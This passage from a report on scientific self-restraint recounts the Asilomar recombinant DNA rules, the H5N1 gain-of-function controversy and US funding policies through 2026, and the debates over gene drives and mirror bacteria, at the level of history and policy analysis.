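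The breach was probably not very dangerous, because the committee had already judged the plasmid acceptable. But it happened in one of the field's most competitive races, and the Harvard team's slower progress shows what a group could lose by waiting. The halt in Cambridge also slowed the Harvard team, so the rules explain only part of the delay.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules

By about the end of 1977, laboratories had carried out more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA without any sign of harm. This record could not rule out rare disasters. If we treat the studies as independent trials, we can conclude from 250 without harm only that the chance of harm was below about 1.2% per study, with 95% confidence.

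The evidence about the bacterium was more convincing. Infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 and dismissed the idea that K-12 could easily turn into a dangerous gut pathogen. In tests, unmodified bacteria generally outcompeted modified ones unless the conditions favoured the added genes. There were also increasing signs that similar gene combinations arose naturally. Several scientists who had called for the moratorium now thought their fears had been exaggerated and opposed new laws. NIH substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978.

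The change of view suited the scientists, who wanted to get back to work. It was also consistent with their 1974 request for a halt until they knew more. Grace points out that much of the effort was useful only if the risk was real, but that better laboratory safety had wider value. Berg later called the improvement in safety one of Asilomar's most important results.

### Rabino's surveys

Isaac Rabino, a researcher at the State University of New York, surveyed genetic engineers after the controversy had died down. He questioned 430 American scientists in 1988–89, European scientists in 1992 and another 1,257 Americans in 1995. He asked mainly about the effects of public attention, regulation and commercial funding, and summarised the results in "The Biotech Future" (*American Scientist*, 1998).

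In the first survey, almost a quarter thought public attention did the field more harm than good, and nearly twice as many thought it did more good than harm. The abstract of Rabino's *The Impact of Activist Pressures on Recombinant DNA Research* adds that 61% agreed that litigation by activists had made it necessary for scientists to be more socially responsible. By 1995, more than half saw public attention as beneficial. The abstract of *Ethical Debates in Genetic Engineering* (online 2016) reports that the scientists in the 1995 survey thought publicly funded researchers should be legally required to consider the environmental effects of their work.

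Rabino reported no results on whether scientists thought the research was inevitable. The closest results are about competition. Fewer than a fifth of the Americans in 1995 thought federal regulation was endangering the country's competitiveness in genetic engineering. In the 1992 survey, more than a third of British scientists and 92% of German ones worried that controversy and regulation would make their country lose its competitive edge. Scientists with this worry presumably expected rivals to continue, which is a narrower belief than thinking the research was inevitable. The published results also do not show whether the worried scientists did more or less about safety in their own laboratories.

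### Asilomar as a model

In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) take the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. The guidelines worked well, but the conditions were unusually good. One agency funded most of the research, the leading scientists supported the halt, and reassuring evidence arrived within about three years. Governments and virologists had a harder time with the later moratoria on gain-of-function virus research, where the pathogens were already dangerous.

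In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, with many more ethicists and policy specialists than in 1975. Groups of participants issued separate appeals, which they called entreaties, instead of adopting a single statement as their predecessors had. The meeting therefore produced no collective verdict on the Asilomar model. One of its themes was the intentional release of organisms, which the 1976 guidelines had prohibited.

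## Gain-of-function research on viruses

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a deadly bird flu virus contagious among mammals. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid" and its success "very bad news". His virus descended from one that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, whereas the hazards that biologists debated at Asilomar in 1975 were hypothetical.

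Gain-of-function research here means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Many biologists use the term more broadly, for any change that gives an organism a new property, and this ambiguity has confused the debate.

### The ferret studies and the biosecurity board

The virus, H5N1 influenza, was devastating flocks of birds. People probably caught it by touching infected birds, and it did not spread from person to person. Some virologists doubted that it could ever adapt to spread between mammals. Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested this in different ways, and each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. The US government had paid for both studies.

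The groups sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what to do about them. In December 2011 the board, which could only advise, voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts, and asked the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Three months later it reviewed revised versions and supported publishing both in full. The vote was unanimous for one paper and 12 to 6 for the other, Fouchier's, according to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The journals published both papers in 2012.

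The board was reviewing finished experiments because the United States had no policy for reviewing them earlier. The board had proposed one in 2007 but, according to *Why has Not There Been More Research of Concern?*, still had no official response when the ferret papers arrived.

### What scientists did before there were rules

During that wait, the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) asked 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences what they were doing about research that others could misuse. They published the results in 2009 as *A Survey of Attitudes and Actions on Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*. About 260 people, or 15% of those who answered the question, said they had changed their conduct because they worried about misuse, although no rule required it. Some had dropped a project, avoided a collaboration or held back results.

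Those figures imply that only about 17% of the people invited answered the question, and people who worry about misuse are more likely to fill in a survey about it. If none of the people who didn't answer had changed anything, the true share would be 2.6%, which would still be a fair number of scientists giving something up without being asked.

The respondents generally preferred self-governance, such as codes of conduct, to compulsory government oversight. They were more willing to accept limits on who could handle dangerous organisms than limits on what scientists could find out or publish. The survey was about misuse and oversight, so it does not show whether the scientists who changed their conduct thought the research was unstoppable. It also does not single out virologists, who were about to face the question in public.

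### The researchers' own pause

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. They insisted that the research was safe and important, but acknowledged the intense public debate and said they wanted time to find solutions. The pause extended to China, where one signatory, Hualan Chen, ran a leading flu laboratory in Harbin.

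The pause on H5N1 transmission research lasted a year. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that some countries had settled their safety conditions and others nearly had. In January 2013, the whole group declared the pause over in a letter by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They asked scientists to keep waiting if they had American funding or worked in countries that had not yet decided on conditions.

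Fouchier and Kawaoka were unlikely to be overtaken during the pause, because they had already finished the disputed experiments and their competitors had stopped too. But they had volunteered to stop for two months and ended up stopping for twelve. Some virologists thought the pause was a mistake. *End of moratorium on influenza H5N1 research* (virology.ws, 2013) calls it "an ill-conceived move" meant to quell public concern.

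### "That risk already exists in nature"

At the press conference announcing the end of the pause, Kawaoka argued that wild viruses were already partway to spreading between mammals, "so that risk already exists in nature" (Scientific American, *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium*). This is an unusual argument for inevitability because it implies that evolution, rather than a rival scientist, would produce the virus anyway.

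*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that all the mutations in Fouchier's virus had been found in natural strains, though not all in the same one. This makes it plausible that such a virus could arise naturally, but doesn't show whether one would appear in five years, in five hundred or at all. Much of the evidence came from the ferret experiments themselves, so when the researchers started, they could not have been confident that such a virus could arise naturally.

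Kawaoka and Fouchier used the argument to oppose prolonging the halt and to support defence. They said that if such a virus was coming, people monitoring wild strains should know what to look for, and governments should prepare. This fits the redirection prediction, but people who wanted to get back to their experiments would say the same thing.

In February 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services turned the argument into a restriction by issuing a framework for deciding whether to fund this kind of H5N1 research. A proposal had to meet seven conditions, and the first was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven. If nature would never produce a virus, it could only start a pandemic by escaping from a laboratory, and studying it would protect hardly anyone. Scientists who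 argued that nature would produce a virus anyway now had to make a case for that before receiving funding.

### Whether the details would have leaked

In 2011 the biosecurity board wanted the missing details to go only to people with a legitimate need for them. Fouchier doubted this was possible and told the *New York Times* that information shared with more than ten people would soon become public. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured eventual publication in full, partly because nobody had a working system for deciding who should get the details.

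Fouchier had already announced the main finding in Malta, but knowing that something can be done is far from having the instructions. In 1939 newspapers reported widely on fission while the number of neutrons it released was still unpublished, and that number turned out to matter. The better argument against redaction was practical. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results on these grounds after submission. A system invented in a few weeks for flu laboratories worldwide would probably have leaked.

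The argument helped defeat secrecy as a safeguard for these two papers, but it also gives governments a reason to step in sooner. If officials cannot contain a result once it exists, they have to decide beforehand whether anyone should produce it. Shortly after the board's reversal, the government adopted a policy that would have covered the ferret studies. The policy was to review proposals that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and might produce any of seven worrying effects.

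Officials later became more cautious about openness too. The 2013 framework required that researchers expect to share their results "broadly", but by 2017 officials had replaced that word with "responsibly".

### Two groups of scientists

In 2014 the leading American government laboratories reported a series of safety lapses. Staff shipped live anthrax bacteria that they thought were dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a culture of a mild flu virus with H5N1. None of the lapses involved gain-of-function research, but these laboratories were supposed to be the best at containment.

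That July a group of scientists calling itself the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. It also wanted these experiments compared with safer ones, and suggested starting with a modern version of the Asilomar process. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, co-founded the group. A rival group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, Scientists for Science, replied that research on dangerous pathogens "can be performed safely and is essential".

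The Cambridge group and Scientists for Science disagreed about whether containment was enough, though neither wanted less of it. The Cambridge group wanted the work to wait for a credible assessment. Scientists for Science thought that the results of such research are often unexpected, which makes it hard to compare risks and benefits accurately. That is a fair point about basic research in general, but it is a weaker reason to go ahead, because a benefit that nobody can measure cannot justify a risk to the whole world.

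Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued in a 2014 article that scientists could learn more useful things by comparing strains that had already infected people, by studying parts of the virus that cannot reproduce, or by working on vaccines that protect against many strains. Defenders of the ferret work replied that none of these could show whether a whole virus would spread through the air between animals. If both claims are true, the two sides disagreed about how useful it was to know whether a virus could spread this way.

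Neither group's case depended on the research being unstoppable. The Cambridge group plainly thought scientists and their funders could hold off on it, and Scientists for Science defended the work on its merits.

### How likely is an escape?

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the danger of this research. American records of laboratories working at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, showed four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They put the chance that one infected worker would set off a widespread outbreak at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Using a range of assumptions about how many people the virus would infect and kill, they estimated an expected toll of 2,000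 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

Fouchier answered in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He objected that the records covered many kinds of pathogens and ordinary facilities. His own facility had extra barriers, and his staff were vaccinated and had antiviral drugs on hand. After allowing for each precaution, he estimated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

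Even the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is more than three million times higher than Fouchier's. Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories may not describe a very good one. But he got his figure by multiplying several small probabilities, which only works if the precautions fail independently. The contaminated flu culture of 2014 suggests how they could fail together. Someone who thinks a tube contains a mild virus may handle it in the wrong room, with the wrong equipment, and see no reason to report a cough. Because people handling viruses can make mistakes like this, a figure in the billions of years is hard to believe.

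The estimates also bear on Kawaoka's argument about nature. As a hypothetical example, if evolution has a 1% chance each year of starting such a pandemic and ten laboratories each add 0.1%, the yearly risk roughly doubles, and the research has to avert half the harm of any such pandemic to leave the world no worse off. If each laboratory adds only 0.01%, the research has to avert about 9%. So even if the natural risk is real, whether the research does more good than harm depends heavily on how safe the laboratories are and how useful their results turn out to be.

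### From a funding pause to case-by-case review

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The Cambridge group had asked for something similar three months earlier, but Epstein describes the pause as a response to the laboratory accidents. Agencies could grant exceptions for work that public health or national security urgently needed. The pause was to last until the government had a new policy, which took three years and involved two international symposia, a contractor's risk-benefit analysis and another report from the biosecurity board.

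The framework that replaced it in December 2017 dropped the lists of viruses and covered any enhanced pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Reviewers outside the funding agency considered whether the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Some researchers objected that nobody can know what a pathogen will be like before making it. Epstein answers that it makes no sense to do an experiment to find out whether it should have been done.

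In seven years the department reviewed four projects. Two had been frozen since 2014, and it approved both with changes. It funded only the less dangerous parts of the third and refused the fourth.

Four is a suspiciously small number of projects to have been reviewed. When Gillum and colleagues surveyed biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. If that doesn't explain the difference, most of this research was escaping review, as Epstein points out.

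A new policy in May 2024 closed some gaps by covering pathogens that cause moderate as well as severe disease and removing an exemption for vaccine development and surveillance. But it also dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle, a decision Epstein finds hard to explain. Researchers could now argue that the knowledge gained from a virus that would never arise naturally might someday be useful enough to justify making it.

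### The funding ban

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an executive order overriding it the day before. On 7 May NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* that it would take no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and intended to suspend existing grants. The government suspended 40 projects that year. About half concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions.

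The permanent rules, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. They forbid federal funding for work that is meant to produce any of seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the results could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful or transmissible, changing which hosts it infects, helping it evade immunity or treatment, and re-creating an extinct pathogen. A new independent body must review borderline proposals. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

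Earlier frameworks let a risky experiment proceed if the laboratory could contain it. Under the 2026 policy, a laboratory's plan for reducing risk has to change the experiment so that the dangerous outcome never happens. In this report's terms, the government has moved from oversight and containment to restraint.

ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, would have preferred containment. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, says in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules for more than a decade, was also dissatisfied and told reporters that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The policy's wording supports his worry. It bans research whose consequences "could"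 be seriously harmful but includes a footnote with instructions to weigh those consequences against possible medical benefits, so two careful reviewers could easily disagree about the same experiment.

Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance on how they would apply the policy. In late November Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for that guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until the agency has set its requirements. NIH is also revising its containment rules, and its draft *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, would replace its recombinant DNA guidelines with rules for all biohazards.

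| Measure | Who started it | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Request to cut details from two papers, 2011 | Government advisory board, which later reversed itself | Secrecy |
| Pause on H5N1 transmission work, 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | Restraint |
| Review of H5N1 funding proposals, 2013 | US health department | Oversight |
| Funding pause, 2014–17 | White House | Restraint |
| Review of enhanced pathogens, 2017 | White House and health department | Oversight |
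| Suspensions and funding ban, 2025–26 | President and White House | Restraint |

The researchers' pause is the only measure in the table that scientists started themselves, and they started it while the board still opposed full publication of their papers.

### Would the work just move?

The remaining argument is that restricting research in one place only moves it elsewhere. NIH made a cautious version of this argument about recombinant DNA in 1976. The three lead flu researchers came close to it in October 2012, when they argued that scientists whose own governments had approved the work should not have to wait for everyone else. National rules did differ, so a scientist could have found easier conditions in another country. Fouchier and colleagues noted that Dutch advisers considered enhanced level 3 containment adequate for these viruses, while Canada required level 4, the highest.

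There is not much evidence that many researchers carried on with other money. The two frozen projects that the health department later approved were Kawaoka's and Fouchier's. Fouchier already worked abroad and was as well placed as anyone to find other funding, yet his American-funded project was still waiting for approval in 2018. Other groups may still have done similar work, and the four-year delay was temporary. But American money paid for so much of the field that withholding it affected research well outside the United States.

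Because restricted research could move to other funders, officials made the rules broader. The 2014 pause applied to every federal agency, so that nobody would think one agency might fund what another had refused. The 2026 policy also requires institutions that receive federal money for life sciences to report dangerous experiments that others pay for.

NIH had funded work on hybrid bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied to it. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in the same city, this decision became the subject of a bitter political dispute, though Epstein finds no definitive evidence either way on whether the virus came from a laboratory. The grant did require the researchers to stop and tell NIH if a hybrid virus grew much faster than the original. The new policy bans federal funding for any life sciences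 research in "countries of concern", but this also prevents NIH from attaching conditions to experiments there.

Privately funded research remains the largest gap in American oversight. Every policy since 2012 has relied on control of federal funding, and the 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping dangerous research by people who receive none will require new legislation. Companies that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the same procedures.

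## Gene drives and mirror bacteria: warnings published before the organisms existed

When American advisers took up Ron Fouchier's flu virus in 2011, the virus already existed. Biologists have twice tried to start the debate earlier. In 2014, a group based mainly at Harvard explained how to build powerful gene drives with new gene-editing tools, and what could go wrong, before anyone had built one. In 2024, a larger group argued that nobody should ever make mirror bacteria, which are cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The Harvard scientists went on to build gene drives, while some of those who warned about mirror bacteria gave up their own work on mirror cells. Kevin Esvelt and George Church signed both warnings, so a difference in temperament does not fully explain the different responses.

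### How a drive spreads

An animal has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and passes on one at random. If it carries an engineered gene on only one chromosome, about half its offspring inherit that gene. A gene drive raises these odds by copying itself onto the matching chromosome. It carries instructions for an enzyme that cuts that chromosome, and the cell may repair the cut using the drive's chromosome as a template. If this happens in the cells that produce eggs or sperm, nearly all the offspring inherit the drive.

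Suppose that 1% of the copies of a gene in a population carry a drive, that the animals mate at random, and that the drive does them no harm and always copies itself. An ordinary copy can then reach the next generation only through an animal with two ordinary copies, so if ordinary copies make up a share *q* of the total, their share in the next generation is *q*². Starting from 0.99, it falls to 0.98, then 0.96, then 0.92, and soon approaches zero. An equally harmless gene without a drive that started at 1% would stay there, apart from chance fluctuations.

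| Generation | Ordinary gene | Idealised drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% |
| 4 | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | 1% | 47% |
| 8 | 1% | 92% |
| 9 | 1% | 99% |

A drive can also spread while harming its carriers. If it copies itself 90% of the time, a carrier with one copy passes it to 95% of its offspring instead of 50%, which is 1.9 times as many. Even if carriers had 40% fewer offspring, a rare drive would become about 14% more common each generation. An ordinary gene that reduced offspring by that much would soon disappear.

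In *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (2014), Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues expected a real gene drive to need several dozen generations to reach a whole population, depending on how many animals people released and how the population mixed. That could mean a few years for mosquitoes. In humans, a drive would be only four times as common as an ordinary altered gene after a century. Drives need sexual reproduction, so they do not work in bacteria or viruses.

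The cell can also repair the cut by joining the broken ends. This usually changes the target sequence so that the enzyme no longer recognises it, which makes the animal's descendants resistant to the drive. How often this happens varies a lot between species. In an early mosquito experiment, cells copied the drive correctly after about 97% of cuts. For a similar drive in fruit flies, the rate was only 2% at first and never rose above 78%.

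### Burt's proposal

*Reflection on the Challenges, Accomplishments, and New Frontiers of Gene Drives* notes that biologists had suggested using naturally occurring drives against pests as early as the 1960s. In 2003 Austin Burt, an evolutionary geneticist at Imperial College London, worked out how to engineer a drive from homing endonuclease genes, natural genes that copy themselves by cutting DNA. He proposed using engineered drives to spread useful genes or to destroy a population. To destroy a population, the drive would disrupt a gene that animals need to survive. Animals with one damaged copy would live and spread the drive while it was rare, and the population would crash as more animals inherited two. Burt calculated that this could eradicate a population in fewer than 20 generations. He warned that the technology was "not to be used lightly" and outlined ways of reversing the changes.

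The technology then made little progress for a decade because each natural enzyme cut one particular sequence and was very hard to redirect. In 2011 Andrea Crisanti's laboratory at Imperial got a drive to spread in caged malaria mosquitoes, but only after giving the mosquitoes the sequence that the enzyme recognises. In *Development of synthetic selfish elements based on modular nucleases in Drosophila melanogaster* (2014), Simoni, Siniscalchi and colleagues tried two kinds of enzyme that are easier to redirect. Up to 70% of the flies' offspring inherited the drives, but the drives tended to fall apart as they copied themselves.

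Burt had therefore given other scientists eleven years' notice. Mosquito researchers used the time to study containment and field trials, according to Esvelt and colleagues, but hardly anyone examined what drives might do to other species. Most people saw no need to, because nobody could build such drives.

### What the Harvard group expected

The gene-editing method CRISPR removed the main obstacle. It uses a bacterial enzyme, Cas9, and a short piece of RNA that guides the enzyme to a chosen sequence, so a researcher only has to change the guide to cut somewhere else. Esvelt, then at Harvard's Wyss Institute, realised that a drive could carry the genes for both the enzyme and the guide, and so edit each new generation by itself. On 17 July 2014 he, Church and their colleagues published the idea, and a companion article in *Science*, led by the MIT political scientist Kenneth Oye, described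 gaps in regulation.

In the technical paper, the group wrote that any of the "rapidly expanding number of laboratories" with Cas9 expertise could attempt to build a drive from Burt's description. They thought the hope of fighting malaria and dengue "virtually ensures that this strategy will eventually be attempted in mosquitoes". If half a dozen or a dozen rounds of design and testing were enough, they wrote, many laboratories would "soon be capable of engineering wild populations".

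These are conditional claims that someone will make the discovery. Esvelt and colleagues also wrote that early success was unlikely and that many of their predictions would probably turn out wrong. They wanted society to judge each proposed drive on its own risks and benefits, after a public discussion that included the communities it would affect, and they did not think the release of drives was inevitable.

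The group's expectation led it to put a lot of effort into safeguards:

- test drives in places where the species cannot survive in the wild, or build them so that they cannot spread in wild animals;
- build a second drive alongside each new one, to undo its changes or protect animals from it;
- monitor the environment for drives by sequencing DNA from samples;
- publish all data and predictive models.

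Before publishing, the group consulted experts in many fields and some environmental organisations, and decided that full transparency was the safest course. Szilard had taken the opposite approach to fission. Openness was less dangerous for a gene drive than for a new virus, because a drive spreads slowly enough for other people to notice it and respond. Publication helped competitors, but it also earned the group credit for the idea, so they gave up little by disclosing it.

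### The fruit flies in San Diego

The forecast soon came true when Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier of the University of California, San Diego, announced a working CRISPR drive in fruit flies in March 2015. They wanted a faster way to breed flies with both copies of a gene mutated, and tested the drive on a gene that gives the flies their normal colour. When females with the drive mated with ordinary males, each daughter inherited a working copy of the gene from her father and should have looked normal. But almost all the daughters were yellow, because the drive had overwritten that copy. About 97% of the offspring inherited the mutation.

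Gantz and Bier knew the method was risky and took precautions with their flies, but they used neither of the two containment strategies that Esvelt and colleagues had recommended. The flies carried both Cas9 and its guide, and the drive targeted a sequence found in wild flies, which are common in San Diego. Only physical barriers kept the drive out of the wild population. Because Gantz and Bier came to the technique with a different purpose, someone would probably have built a drive fairly soon even if the Harvard group had kept quiet.

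That summer more than two dozen researchers, including Burt, Church, Esvelt, Gantz and Bier, published joint recommendations in *Science* for laboratory work. They disagreed about which form of confinement was best, so they advised using more than one. They also asked researchers not to send drive-carrying organisms to other laboratories until there were formal guidelines. The scientists who had just taken the larger risk helped write these recommendations, which let everyone keep working. By the end of the year two teams had built CRISPR drives in malaria mosquitoes.

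### Drives with limits

A *split drive* carries the guide but not the gene for Cas9, which sits elsewhere in the genome and is inherited normally. The drive copies itself only in animals that have both. If a few animals escape and mate with wild ones, fewer of their descendants inherit both parts in each generation, and the drive soon stops spreading. Church and Esvelt's group tested this in yeast in 2015. The drive reached more than 99% of the offspring when Cas9 was present and spread no faster than an ordinary gene without it. Researchers later built split drives in flies and in the mosquito that carries dengue.

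Esvelt's *daisy-chain drive* extends the idea to several parts. Part C causes part B to copy itself, and B does the same for part A, which carries the change people want. Nothing copies C, so it becomes rarer as the released animals mate with wild ones. B then stops spreading, and then A does. In principle, people could alter a local population by choosing how many animals to release and how long to make the chain. *Global Governing Bodies* describes such drives as designed to eventually disappear from a population. The evidence for this came mostly from mathematical models, which assume that the parts stay separate. If a stretch of DNA moved from one part to another, the chain could become a loop that kept itself going. Esvelt's group reduced this risk by designing guide RNAs with very little sequence in common.

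A *reversal drive* spreads through the population and overwrites the first drive. This also worked in yeast, and in 2020 Bier and Gantz's laboratory reported genetic elements that could stop or delete a drive in caged flies. The prospects in the wild are less certain. Modelling at North Carolina State University suggested in 2017 that a reversal drive might never eliminate its target, and that the two drives and the wild gene could persist together. Esvelt and colleagues had already pointed out that reversing a genetic change would not necessarily repair the ecological damage it had done. A reversal drive also leaves its own Cas9 and guides in the population.

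Burt has also worked on local control. In *Engineering drive–selection balance for localized population suppression with neutral dynamics*, Willis and Burt (2025) propose a gene that kills or sterilises animals with two copies, as well as any offspring that do not inherit it from a single-copy carrier. The gene's advantage in inheritance roughly cancels the harm it does, so it neither spreads through the whole species nor disappears quickly. They calculate that it could be up to 100 times as efficient as methods such as releasing sterile males.

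Laboratory tests of unrestricted drives showed why local ones would be useful. In 2018 Crisanti's group released a CRISPR drive into two caged populations of malaria mosquitoes, and both died out within 7 to 11 generations. The drive targeted a gene that tolerates hardly any change, so resistance did not prevent the collapse.

### Esvelt's regret

The 2014 paper suggested that drives could control or eradicate invasive species "from islands or possibly entire continents". It noted that such a drive might reach the species' native range, perhaps because somebody carried it there, and proposed ways to reduce the risk. New Zealand, which planned to eradicate rats, stoats and possums by 2050, was an obvious place to try such a drive.

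In November 2017 Esvelt told *The New York Times* that promoting gene drives for conservation had been "an embarrassing mistake". He and colleagues had modelled the drives that laboratories were then building and found that releasing a few animals could be enough for a drive to spread to most connected populations, even if some animals were resistant. With the New Zealand geneticist Neil Gemmell, he argued that people should not use self-spreading drives for conservation. If New Zealand released such a drive in rats, one stowaway on a ship could carry it to the rest of the world. He still thought that malaria might justify a self-spreading drive, because the affected countries could decide together and the benefit was so large.

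Esvelt regretted encouraging a use of gene drives before he understood how hard it would be to confine. He did not conclude that he should have kept the idea secret, and he did not treat the use of drives as inevitable, since he was trying to persuade conservationists to give up one such use. By July 2026 such uses were "still largely at proof-of-concept stage", according to the Gene Drive Network's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026), which supports developing them.

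### The argument over a moratorium

Because a gene drive can cross borders, opponents took their case to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that nearly every country except the United States has joined. Before its conference in December 2016, 160 campaign groups called for a moratorium on applied research, development and release. They argued that nobody could recall a drive or obtain consent from everyone it might affect. Supporters of the research answered that malaria was killing hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them children, and that a halt would prevent scientists from finding out whether drives were safe. The US National Academies had concluded that June that drives were not ready for release but that research should continue in stages.

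The member countries did not adopt a moratorium. In 2018 they agreed to consider releases only after a case-by-case risk assessment, with measures to limit harm. Where appropriate, developers should also seek the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities. Both sides claimed success, because research could continue and opponents had grounds for challenging almost any release. The campaigners had the stronger case on consent, which Esvelt and colleagues had practically conceded by calling spread across borders a near-certainty. But that case applied to releasing drives, not to contained experiments, which were also the only way to test the safeguards.

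On 22 August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government ordered Target Malaria, an international research project that Burt helped to lead, to stop all its activities in the country and destroy its samples. The project had released sterile modified mosquitoes there in 2019 and, eleven days before the order, a second strain modified to have mostly male offspring. Neither strain carried a gene drive, and the changes would have faded from the wild population. The project's partners in other countries could continue, so the order did not end research on gene drives. But anyone who wants to use a drive against malaria has to work where malaria is common, and needs permission from the government there.

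In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. It also adopted a policy of judging uses of synthetic biology case by case. The votes do not bind governments, but they mattered to both sides because many governments look to the IUCN for advice on conservation.

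Members of the biodiversity convention meanwhile disagreed about whether to keep assessing synthetic biology. Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the technology, reported in 2024 that the convention's earlier expert group had assessed engineered gene drives as one of five priority topics. In a later bulletin for the same campaign group, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, describe talks in Nairobi that summer on whether to appoint new experts to assess synthetic biology. Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania supported the proposal, while Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe opposed it, and Panama called the process a poor use of resources. Negotiators left the whole proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The treaty's members met in Yerevan in October and adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment of modified organisms, according to the Convention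 on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

The Gene Drive Network and Third World Network both had a stake in the outcome, and they gave opposite accounts of the evidence. The Gene Drive Network wrote of "vast, cross-cutting benefits", while Third World Network found current benefits to biodiversity "sorely lacking". They disagreed partly because the Gene Drive Network counted benefits that research might bring, and Third World Network counted only those shown so far.

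### The case against making mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and some biologists had hoped to assemble them into a living mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a University of Minnesota synthetic biologist who was working towards one, called the idea "inherently incredibly cool". Zimmer (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that she thought of it as a second tree of life.

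Esvelt began to take the danger of mirror bacteria seriously as making them became more feasible. This time, instead of publishing first, he went to biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with catastrophic risks. They brought together scientists working on mirror cells with immunologists, ecologists and plant biologists, and the group spent weeks looking for flaws in the argument. Vaughn Cooper, who studies evolution at the University of Pittsburgh, told Zimmer that they had all tried to "shoot it down" without success.

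In December 2024 *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues, alongside a 299-page technical report. The article warned that immune systems, which recognise microbes by their molecular shapes, might miss mirror bacteria. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that normally prepares proteins for immune recognition, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin or gut. The body usually clears them, but mirror bacteria might survive and multiply until they killed their host. Animals and plants might be vulnerable for the same reason.

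Outside a host, the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might not be able to digest them. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out fatal infections in a substantial fraction of the world's plant and animal species. They admitted that their analysis was uncertain, and no one could test it directly without making the organism. But most of them had been sceptical at first, and some had a professional interest in finding the risk exaggerated.

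### Why they thought it was preventable

Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to build mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. In a later article for Think Global Health, two members of the group gave a range of 10 to 30 years. On one likely route, scientists would first have to learn to build an ordinary bacterium entirely from synthetic parts, which nobody has done, and then make mirror versions of all those parts. Ordinary bacteria cannot evolve into mirror bacteria, because every important molecule would have to reverse at once.

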